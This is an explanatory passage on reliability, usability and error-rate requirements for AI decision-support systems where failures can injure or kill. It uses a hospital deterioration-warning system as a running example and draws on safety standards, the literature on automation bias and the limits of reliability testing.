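# Reliability and usability requirements for AI decision-support systems where failures injure or kill

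## What a decision-support system is and what counts as failure

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or recommends an action, for a person who decides. Radiologists use such systems to look for tumours in scans, pilots to choose routes, air-defence crews to sort the aircraft on a radar picture, and military targeting staff to rank possible targets. Many newer systems contain a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rules from past data. The operator, the person who uses the output to decide or act, makes the final decision and is therefore responsible for noticing when the software is wrong.

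*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on people who work with AI where a failure can kill or seriously injure someone, or seriously damage the environment or property. Its examples range from construction to space flight. Defence is not among them but fits the definition. In all these fields, the software's accuracy is only part of what matters, because a correct output is useless if it arrives late, appears on a screen nobody is looking at, or goes to an operator who has learned to ignore it.

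### One warning, from the bed to the doctor

Suppose a hospital runs a system that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. One patient had bowel surgery two days ago and is developing an infection. At 02:00, a clip on his finger measures his pulse and blood oxygen, while a nurse counts his breaths and types the number into his electronic record. The hospital network carries these values to a server, where a model combines them with his age, blood tests and earlier readings. The model estimates a 12% chance that he will die or need intensive care within a day.

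The software compares the score with a threshold the hospital set in advance, here 8%. Since 12% is higher, a warning appears at the nurses' desk and on the phone of the man's nurse. The nurse opens his record, goes to the bed, finds him confused and breathing fast, judges that the warning is right, and calls the doctor on duty.

Each of these steps can fail in a way that the staff would notice, and in a way that they probably would not.

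| Step | Loud failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The clip falls off and the monitor beeps | The nurse, short of time, estimates 16 breaths a minute; the true figure is 26 |
| Data transfer | An error message reports a lost connection | The server goes on using the values from 22:00 |
| Model score | The program crashes and the score field stays empty | A heart drug keeps the man's pulse slow, and the model returns 3% |
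| Threshold | A wrong setting triggers a warning for every patient | Someone has set the threshold at 15%, and a score of 12% triggers nothing |
| Display | The screen goes blank | The warning appears at the desk but not on the nurse's phone |
| Nurse's judgement | The nurse rejects the warning aloud and a colleague objects | The nurse takes the warning for another false alarm and moves on |
| Action | The doctor's phone rings unanswered | The nurse's message goes to a doctor whose shift has ended, and the nurse believes that help is coming |

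A silent failure is usually more dangerous than an obvious one, even when the underlying fault is small. A nurse who sees a blank screen knows that the system is down and can check patients with a thermometer and a watch, but nothing prompts the nurse to do so when the system shows an incorrect score of 3%.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) makes the same distinction for computer engineers, but uses the terms "signaled" and "unsignaled". It reserves "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning here. The signal comes from a mechanism that checks the output, and that mechanism can err by reporting a fault that does not exist or by missing one that does. The paper also separates failures of content from failures of timing, such as a correct warning about bed 14 that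 arrives at 05:00.

Their account of how failures spread explains why silent failures are hard to trace. When one component fails, its wrong output becomes a faulty input to the next. If the network stalls and the server keeps the readings from 22:00, the model, threshold and display all work properly on outdated data, and the nurse sees a score with no sign of the fault.

Even a complete crash can go unnoticed, because a warning system is normally silent when nothing is wrong. A nurse whose phone has not buzzed cannot tell whether the ward is calm or the server has crashed. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had a similar problem when it left Zeebrugge in 1987. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) recounts that he could not see the bow doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show their position, so he could only assume that the crew had closed them.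 The doors were open, and for this and several other reasons the ferry capsized, killing 193 people.

### Reliability, availability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The conditions are essential. Leveson observes that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would call the brakes unreliable, because they were not designed to stop the car in that distance. Similarly, a model built for adults does not become unreliable if it gives a child the wrong score, though the child may still be harmed. The required probability depends on how much harm a failure can do.

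Availability is the share of time in which a system is working when needed. Simpkiss (2009), in *Human Systems Integration Requirements Pocket Guide*, a US Air Force handbook, gives a formula for it:

availability = T / (T + M + D)

Here T is the average running time between maintenance stops, M is the average maintenance time, and D is the average delay while people wait for parts or support. Suppose the ward system runs for 700 hours between breakdowns, a technician needs 2 hours to repair it, and the ward waits 18 hours for the technician. Availability is then 700/720, or about 97.2%, which leaves the ward without warnings for 20 hours in a 30-day month. The handbook also lists inherent availability, which ignores the waiting and is 700/702, or about 99.7%, for the same system. A supplier could therefore quote 99.7% and a ward sister 97.2%, and both would be right. Under both measures,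 a server that is running normally on stale readings counts as available.

Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A reliable system can still be unsafe. A chemical plant, for example, can turn out its product on schedule for years while it leaks poison into the neighbourhood. Suppose the ward system's specification calls for a score for every patient with a full set of readings. Restless, confused patients pull the clip off their finger, so they have no full set, receive no score and trigger no warning. Because confusion is also a sign of deterioration, the software could meet its specification every night and still miss some of the sickest people on the ward.

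Conversely, an unreliable system can be safe. Suppose a system crashes every week but sounds an alarm at the desk each time. The ward then switches to its fallback mode (the planned way of working when the system is wrong, degraded or unavailable), in which nurses check every patient by hand each hour. As long as there are enough nurses for these checks, the crashes need not hurt anyone. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

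The system that skipped the restless patients met its specification, but Avižienis and colleagues would still say it failed. They measure failure against what the system is for, and they treat a specification that describes this badly as a fault in itself. They accept that failures can then be "subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise one only by its consequences. This wider definition suits a hospital better, because counting only departures from the specification would leave out every skipped patient. The narrower definition is still needed for measurement, because nobody can calculate a probability of failure without first fixing which events count. In practice, a hospital has to measure reliability against the specification and then ask separately whether a system that meets the specification is safe.

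### Usability and the errors of operators

The ISO standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials used relative to the results achieved. Satisfaction is the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

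Accuracy in this definition refers to what users achieve, which an accurate model does not guarantee. Suppose the ward model's scores are almost always right, but the nurse must leave the bedside, log in to a separate program and type in the patient's number to see one. With eight patients to look after, the nurse checks once a shift, and the correct score for bed 14 goes unread until morning. The system is unusable on that ward despite its accuracy. The same software might do well in an intensive care unit, where a nurse has one or two patients and a computer beside each bed. ISO therefore treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product, so a supplier cannot certify it once for every hospital.

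ISO lists usability and avoidance of harm as separate outcomes. For example, a button that dismisses a warning with one tap is quick, and nurses may like it, but it may also make it easier to dismiss the wrong warning.

A use error is an action, or a failure to act, by a user that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. For example, a nurse might dismiss the warning for bed 14 when they meant to dismiss the one for bed 15. ISO adapted the definition from a standard for medical devices. It prefers "use error" to the older term "user error", which implies that the user is at fault, because the cause may be a poor match between the person, the screen, the task and the surroundings. Equipment malfunctions are not use errors, but that boundary is hard to draw with statistical models. A model that gives some patients the wrong score is working as designed.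 If a nurse follows one of those scores, the equipment has not malfunctioned and the nurse has done what the maker expected.

Researchers have more specific terms for what goes wrong between an operator and automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to put a system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It can lead to two kinds of error:

- A commission error is acting on wrong advice. A warning names bed 14 because the network has mixed up two patients' readings, and the nurse calls the doctor to a man who is sitting up and talking normally.
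- An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The man in bed 14 looks grey and breathes fast, but no warning has come, and the nurse walks past.

Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. A nurse who rarely double-checks a system that is almost never wrong may be spending time sensibly, but a nurse who checks a less reliable system just as rarely is complacent. Complacency concerns how often an operator checks over weeks and months, whereas automation bias concerns how the operator weighs evidence in a particular case. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had usually studied the two separately, and proposes a single model, based on attention, to explain both.

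Researchers agree less on what automation bias is. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss one account that treats it as a mental shortcut and another that treats it as excessive trust. The definition above fits either account because it describes what the operator does and leaves the cause open to experiment. On both accounts, the goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator who ignores every warning avoids all commission errors but fails to help the patient when a warning is correct.

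### Four stages that software can take over

How much work is left for an operator depends on which parts the designers have automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage a little or a lot, independently of the others.

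The ward system automates most of the gathering, although a nurse still counts breaths. It automates all of the scoring, including the calculation of the 12%, and leaves acting to people. Choosing is harder to classify, because the hospital made part of the choice for every future patient when it set the threshold at 8% in a meeting months earlier. The nurse decides whether to call the doctor only for patients above that threshold. A patient at 7% triggers no warning for the nurse to judge.

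Small design changes move a system along these stages. A screen that only plots pulse and temperature gathers information. If the hospital adds "call the emergency team" to each warning, the software plays a larger part in the decision. If the software pages the team directly, it also takes over the action, and for that step it no longer fits the definition of decision support. In air defence, the equivalent steps are plotting a radar track, labelling it as a hostile missile, recommending that the crew fire, and firing.

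Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Before the hospital bought the system, the nurse's task was to find sick patients. Now the nurse must also judge warnings about them, which requires some knowledge of how the warnings go wrong.

### How this differs from a consumer app

An app that recommends films also gathers information, analyses it and ranks the options. ISO would class it as a consumer product, acquired and used by an individual for personal rather than professional purposes. The two kinds of software overlap somewhat, since a navigation app on a driver's phone is a consumer product and can contribute to a crash. But the film app and the ward system differ in ways that make the usual habits of software development a poor guide to building the ward system.

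An error in the ward system can harm a patient who did not choose the software and never sees its screen, whereas an error in the film app gives only its user a dull evening. ISO's definition of harm from use includes negative consequences for anyone with a stake in the system, so it covers these patients. A survey showing that nurses are satisfied with the system is therefore weak evidence that patients are safe.

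The viewer can also stop the film, but nobody can undo the hours in which the infection of the man in bed 14 went untreated, and a crew cannot recall most missiles after launch. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if its harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. Nearly all the film app's failures are minor. The ward system can fail in both ways, since a needless warning may take five minutes of a nurse's time and a missing one may lead to a patient's death.

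Users also differ in how much time they have to check an output. A viewer choosing what to watch can read reviews all evening, while a nurse may have a few minutes between patients and an air-defence crew may have seconds. Telling operators to verify every output achieves little if their work leaves no time to do so.

A nurse who dislikes a ward's decision-support system cannot delete it, because the hospital chose it and the nurse's shifts require using it. Nurses who find the system hard to use are more likely to work around it or stop reading its warnings. The supplier may never hear of either problem, whereas the maker of a film app sees the number of users fall when dissatisfied viewers delete it.

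Finally, makers of consumer apps can release a product with known gaps, collect crash reports and complaints, and fix the faults within days. That is reasonable when each fault does little harm and users notice it. On the ward, a fault may kill a patient before anyone finds it, and a silent failure produces no crash report. If the man in bed 14 dies after a score of 3%, his infection will seem enough to explain his death. Nobody can patch the software until someone goes back through that night's records and notices that the server was still using the 22:00 readings at 02:00.

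## Turning possible harm into a reliability target

A fault in a ward's warning system can kill a patient before anyone finds it, so the system's makers have to decide before release how rare each dangerous failure must be. To reach that figure, safety engineers usually list the hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, set a tolerable frequency of harm, and divide that frequency among the parts of the system. Nobody has solved the separate problem of showing that finished software meets the strictest targets.

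### From hazard to number

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The main hazard on the ward is a patient who deteriorates without anyone responding in time. Another is a stream of needless warnings that keeps nurses away from other patients.

Examining a system function by function reveals hazards that a developer might otherwise overlook. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) did this for AI that advises air-defence crews in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. They split an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, and looked for failures in each. For a ship defending itself, they identified two hazards that flawed training data could cause: a hostile attack could get through, or the ship could attack someone who is not hostile. A developer who lists only the first hazard may make the software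 quicker to label aircraft as hostile, which makes the second more likely.

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, then rates each hazard for severity and probability. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a guide to defence purchasing, notes that hazards from AI and autonomy must go through the same process. A catastrophic hazard can cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one can leave someone with a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one can cost someone a day's work, and a negligible one does less than that. The probability levels refer to the life of one item, and an appendix offers example figures for them. Together the two ratings give a level of risk:

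| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

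Suppose that two patients a week deteriorate on the ward, that staff miss 1 in 1,000 of these deteriorations, and that 1 in 10 missed patients dies as a result. If the hospital keeps the system for ten years, about 1,040 patients will deteriorate, and the chance that at least one of them dies because of a miss is about 10%. That puts a catastrophic hazard on the border between "frequent" and "probable", and the risk is high in either category. A target therefore means little unless it is specified per patient, per hour or per system lifetime.

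ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Its guidance separates the two probabilities in the ward example: the chance that a hazardous situation arises (1 in 1,000) and the chance that it then leads to harm (1 in 10). The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

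Both standards allow for software, whose failure probability is often unknown. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability lists the possible consequences and judges the risk from them. MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, so a program that fires a weapon needs more rigorous analysis and testing than one that only informs the crew.

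The tolerable frequency is a value judgement, and a sensible starting point is the harm that already occurs. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk. Suppose that ward nurses working without software respond too late to 1 deteriorating patient in 10. With the figures above, about one patient a year dies as a result. If the hospital decides to tolerate one such death per ward in a hundred years, staff can respond too late to no more than about 1 deteriorating patient in 1,000. That risk is a hundredth of the present one, but the military table would still rate it as high.

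The hospital can now divide the target of 1 missed deterioration in 1,000 between the nurses' rounds and the warning system. Nurses on their rounds miss 1 in 10. If the rounds and the warnings fail independently, the warnings can miss up to 1 in 100, because 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000. Within the warning system, the failure rates add, because a failure in any part loses the warning. The hospital might allow 0.2% for measurement, 0.1% for the network, 0.5% for the model and 0.2% for the display and the nurse's phone.

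The multiplication is the weakest part of this calculation because it assumes that the rounds and the warnings fail independently. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, counts two layers of protection as independent only if someone can show that no single cause could make both fail. If nurses look less closely at patients because no warning has reached their phones, the rounds miss the same deteriorations as the warnings. In the worst case the ward misses 1 deterioration in 100, ten times its target.

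### Standard levels in industry and aviation

Some industries use ready-made bands. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown in chemical plants and automatic train stops, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Rausand gives the limits:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed at most once a year |
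|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

At SIL 1, a system in constant use is allowed to fail dangerously once every 100,000 to 1 million hours. The ward's warning chain faces about 104 deteriorations a year and is allowed to miss 1 in 100, so it would fail about once every 8,400 hours, roughly twelve times too often for SIL 1. Many prediction models would probably miss more than 1 in 100.

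IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, allows no target stricter than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a single system. The draft describes this limit as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

Aviation uses the same figure, one in a billion flight hours, for each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. The calculation assumes that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total. Littlewood and Strigini consider the figure reasonable because it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a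 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. They also note that the requirement excluded software faults.

US rules for large aircraft, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also require that no single failure result in a catastrophic failure condition. A low calculated probability of failure does not satisfy this requirement, so even a part with an excellent record needs a backup or other safeguard.

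### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a developer tests the warning chain on n deteriorating patients and it warns correctly about every one. If the true chance of a miss is p for each patient, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), start from the same formula. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

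(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The developer therefore needs about 3,000 deteriorating patients and no misses to support a target of 1 in 1,000. One ward would take 29 years to see that many, and 30 wards would take about a year. Supporting the warning chain's own allotment of 1 in 100 takes only 300 patients, again with no misses. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need roughly 4,700 patients to support 1 in 1,000.

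For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the same rule requires 3 billion hours without failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for 1,000 machines running at the same time.

These calculations apply only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Hourly scores from the same patient are related, so 3,000 scores from 40 patients are not 3,000 independent trials. Data from patients who stay well also cannot show how often the system misses a deterioration. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody can yet calculate how a result from one environment carries over to another. A test with no misses among surgical patients therefore does not establish the miss rate on a heart ward.

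### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered several ways to avoid the waiting time. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the reliability aviation requires after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

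Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining ones rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In data from a command and control system, testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

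Redundancy is another way engineers might try to avoid such long tests. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program. In one of their scenarios, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures even if the true rate were several hundred times higher than independence predicts.

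Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be in a program that has not yet failed. If the program has run for time T without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should put the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure at T/(T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving it the same chance of running another billion.

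Prior knowledge helps, but it also needs evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, the same reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next will succeed, which is well below near-certainty. A good method and a long test together support a stronger claim than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain is much too small to meet the strictest targets.

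Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in service, because a test can run through those inputs much faster. At a tenth of a second per test case, a program that receives one input a day could demonstrate aviation's level of reliability in about 1.3 years of testing. A ward model also receives inputs slowly enough that a computer can replay years of hospital records in a night.

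The replay is limited, however, by the number of recorded patients who deteriorated, and someone must decide the right answer for each. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the method of judging answers. If doctors reading old notes misjudge 1 case in 100, their judgments cannot confirm a failure rate of 1 in a million.

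Software can still be highly reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite US telephone switches that reportedly were down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in 1990. Operators knew this from long use of many copies, but a hospital needs evidence that a system is reliable before using it on the first patient.

### What machine learning adds

The limits above apply to any complex software, but machine-learning models make it harder to get even modest evidence of reliability. Engineers can write down what a brake controller should do for each input, but nobody can list every combination of readings that means a patient is deteriorating. That difficulty is a large part of the reason for using a model. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, lists the lack of an advance specification as one of the problems in checking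 AI, along with limited test coverage and change over time.

Developers resort to past cases that people have labelled, and some of those labels are wrong. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) cites a study of ten major datasets that found an average label error rate of 3.4%. If the hospital's test records had errors at that rate, it could not tell a model that misses 1 patient in 1,000 from one that misses 1 in 100.

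A model's errors also tend to cluster in cases unlike its training data. The 3/n rule bounds the average miss rate across all test patients, but the rate in a small group can be much higher. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test patients take a heart drug that slows the pulse. Even if the model misses none of them, the bound for that group is about 3/30, or 10%. A hospital that moves the system to a heart ward, where many patients take the drug, can rely only on the 10% bound.

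The world also changes after a model is trained. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* describes an image classifier that relies on old training data and labels a school as a weapons facility. Updates can correct such errors but can also introduce new ones. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that after any fix, only a long run without failure can show that the new version is at least as good as the old one. If a supplier updates the ward model every month, a single ward sees about nine deteriorating patients per version. The supplier can rerun stored cases on each new version, but those cases no longer count as independent trials if the supplier also adjusts the model until it gets them right.

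The standards do not yet fully cover AI. ISO/IEC sorts AI into three classes: class I, which existing safety standards can handle; class II, which needs additional methods; and class III, for which no adequate methods are known. IEC's draft covers class I and, in combination with a companion specification, class II. Part of that specification was still an ISO/IEC draft in April 2026. For class III, IEC's draft extends safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the model. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the finished edition.

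### How engineers narrow the gap

A supplier can restrict the system to conditions that the tests covered. The ward software might score only adults who do not take pulse-slowing drugs and whose readings are less than an hour old. For anyone else it should display "no score", so that staff can see the system has not assessed the patient instead of getting a wrong score they may not notice. Nurses still have to check the excluded patients by hand, including the restless ones who pull off their clips, so a long list of exclusions can leave few patients for the system to score.

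A simple independent monitor can catch some of the remaining failures. ISO/IEC describes a supervision function that keeps an AI system's behaviour within safe limits. On the ward, this could be a short program that blocks scores based on old readings and calls the nurse whenever a patient takes more than 25 breaths a minute, whatever the model's score. Engineers can check a few fixed rules far more thoroughly than a model with millions of learned values.

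Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article recommends more attention to evidence that a program has no faults, which is realistic only for simple software. Suppose the model misses 1 patient in 100 and reviewers are 99% confident that the monitor is free of faults. Because whether the monitor has a fault does not depend on which patient the model misses, the pair should fail for at most about 1 patient in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100) for dangers that the monitor's rules cover. But if a nurse enters a breathing rate of 16 when the true rate is 26, the model and the monitor both receive the wrong number, and even a fault-free monitor would not raise an alarm.

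Redundancy also adds less protection when the components share weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written versions of a program fail together partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Experiments suggest that using several versions improves reliability, but by much less than if they failed independently. Two models trained on the same hospital's records would probably both underestimate the risk to the man whose heart drug keeps his pulse slow. A sensor that counts breaths automatically is likely to add more protection than a second model, because it supplies new information.

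Engineers bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In the words of IEC's draft, it provides "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence". Part of a safety case for the ward might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses at most 1 deterioration in 200 | It missed none of 600 past patients | This ward's patients may differ from those 600 |
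| Old readings never produce a score | Engineers analysed the monitor's code and cut the network during a test | The server's clock may be wrong |
| Nurses' rounds alone catch 9 deteriorations in 10 | Records from before the system arrived | Nurses may check less once they have it |
| Updates do not make the system worse | The supplier repeats every test before each release | Developers may have tuned the model to the test cases |

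The last column is the most useful to a reviewer because the ward's target of 1 in 1,000 depends on all four claims, and a test report for the model would support only the first.

### The charge of false precision

Some safety engineers object to putting probabilities on software faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that practitioners they respect consider such figures infeasible and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Ladkin (2005) says that if claims of ultra-low failure rates cannot be demonstrated, it is "best simply to give them up".

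These critics can cite the standards themselves. In its draft, the IEC concedes that the probability of failures from design faults "cannot in general be quantified", yet it lets a supplier claim the target figure after meeting all the standard's requirements. Littlewood and Strigini find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still do not agree on what following its recommended practices proves. Targets have nevertheless become stricter. One British nuclear protection system needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and planners of a later one asked for 10⁻⁹.

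Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how little an impressive figure can mean. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models meet their claimed accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% prove much worse, at 10⁻² per flight. For a passenger who cannot tell which model is which, the risk is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, so improving the claim from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ would change nothing.

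The same calculation is also the best reply to the objection, because only using probabilities can expose the weakness. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a calculation should reveal when the grounds for confidence are limited. It also shows which evidence would help. If engineers could show that the risk is no higher than 10⁻⁴ even when the analysis is badly wrong, the total would fall to about 10⁻⁵, a hundredfold improvement. Strigini adds that safe operation under strict monitoring justifies more confidence over time.

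Ashmore, of the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that quantifying software reliability is important and sometimes possible, but unlikely to be practical in every case. He adds that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

That position suits decision support well because many of its useful targets can be tested. A hospital can check a claim of 1 miss in 100 with 300 deteriorating patients. A supplier who refuses to state any figure makes a weak system harder to detect. If a supplier claims one failure in a billion for the same model, the hospital should treat the figure as a design goal and ask what protects the patient when the model is wrong.

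## Error rates, rare events and false alarms

A target such as 1 miss in 100 limits misses but not false alarms, which are warnings about patients who are not deteriorating. A system that warned about every patient would never miss anyone, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same alarm setting.

### Why most warnings about rare events are false

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients the system flags, and specificity is the share of stable patients it does not flag. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ward patients deteriorate and the system has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 17 of the 20 and misses 3. It also flags 10% of the 980 stable patients, which makes 98 false alarms. Nurses therefore receive 115 warnings, of which only 17 are correct. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are correct, is about 15%.

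The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 49 stable patients for every one who deteriorates. PPV therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients examined:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In an intensive care unit where 200 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same error rates would give 170 true alarms and 80 false ones, a PPV of 68%. Among healthier patients, of whom 2 in 1,000 deteriorate, the PPV would be under 2%. A general ward therefore cannot rely on a PPV that a supplier measured in intensive care.

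Overall accuracy is even less useful. The ward system classifies 899 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a program that never warned anyone would classify about 980 correctly.

Warnings with a PPV of 15% still have some value. They direct the nurse to patients whose risk is about seven times the average, and only 3 of the 885 patients without a warning deteriorate. Whether that justifies 98 false alarms depends on the consequences of each one.

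### Moving the threshold

Signal detection theory treats the scores of deteriorating and stable patients as two overlapping bell curves. The threshold is a line across both. Lowering it catches more of the patients who deteriorate and also more of those who do not. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For the ward system, d′ is 1.04 + 1.28, or about 2.3. The hospital can choose the threshold, but d′ depends on the model and its data. If the curves have equal widths and the scores are true probabilities, the choices look like this:

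| Warn above a risk of | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | Misses | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 95% | 75% | 19 | 1 | 245 | 7% |
| 2.6% | 85% | 90% | 17 | 3 | 98 | 15% |
| 8% | 70% | 96% | 14 | 6 | 39 | 26% |
| 14% | 60% | 98% | 12 | 8 | 20 | 38% |

The warning system's share of the ward's safety target was to miss no more than 1 deterioration in 100. This model would have to flag about half of all stable patients to achieve that.

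Researchers usually report discrimination, a model's ability to separate patients who deteriorate from those who do not, as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the table has an AUROC of about 0.95, higher than that of most of the deployed systems described below.

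Reducing missed cases and false alarms at the same time requires better information. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Singapore that reads doctors' notes as well as measurements. It outperformed physicians, raising early detection of sepsis by 32% and cutting false positives by up to 17%.

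### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Let M be the harm from failing to warn about a patient who deteriorates, F the harm from a false alarm, and p the patient's risk. Warning is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

A threshold of 8% therefore implies that a miss is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a hospital that disagrees should change it. Lowering the threshold from 8% to 2.6% catches three more patients but adds 59 false alarms, or about 20 for each additional patient. Lowering it further to 0.7% catches two more patients but adds about 74 false alarms for each. If the hospital considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms, 2.6% is the best of the four settings.

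That ratio may look far too low. If 1 in 10 missed patients dies, as in the earlier example, it treats one death as being as bad as 500 false alarms. At five minutes each, those alarms take about 42 hours of nursing time, and most people would pay 42 hours' wages to save a life.

The burden of warnings should be measured in staff time rather than wages, because a ward cannot hire another nurse at 02:00. Responding to warnings takes time from rounds and from other patients, some of whom are deteriorating without a warning. At 0.7% the warnings take 22 hours per 1,000 patients, compared with under 10 hours at 2.6%. False alarms also do more harm when the ward is short of staff, so a threshold that suits a weekday may be too low for a night shift.

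Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied the same reasoning to a model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Their method, decision curve analysis, calculates a net benefit for each threshold t:

net benefit = true alarms / patients − (false alarms / patients) × t / (1 − t)

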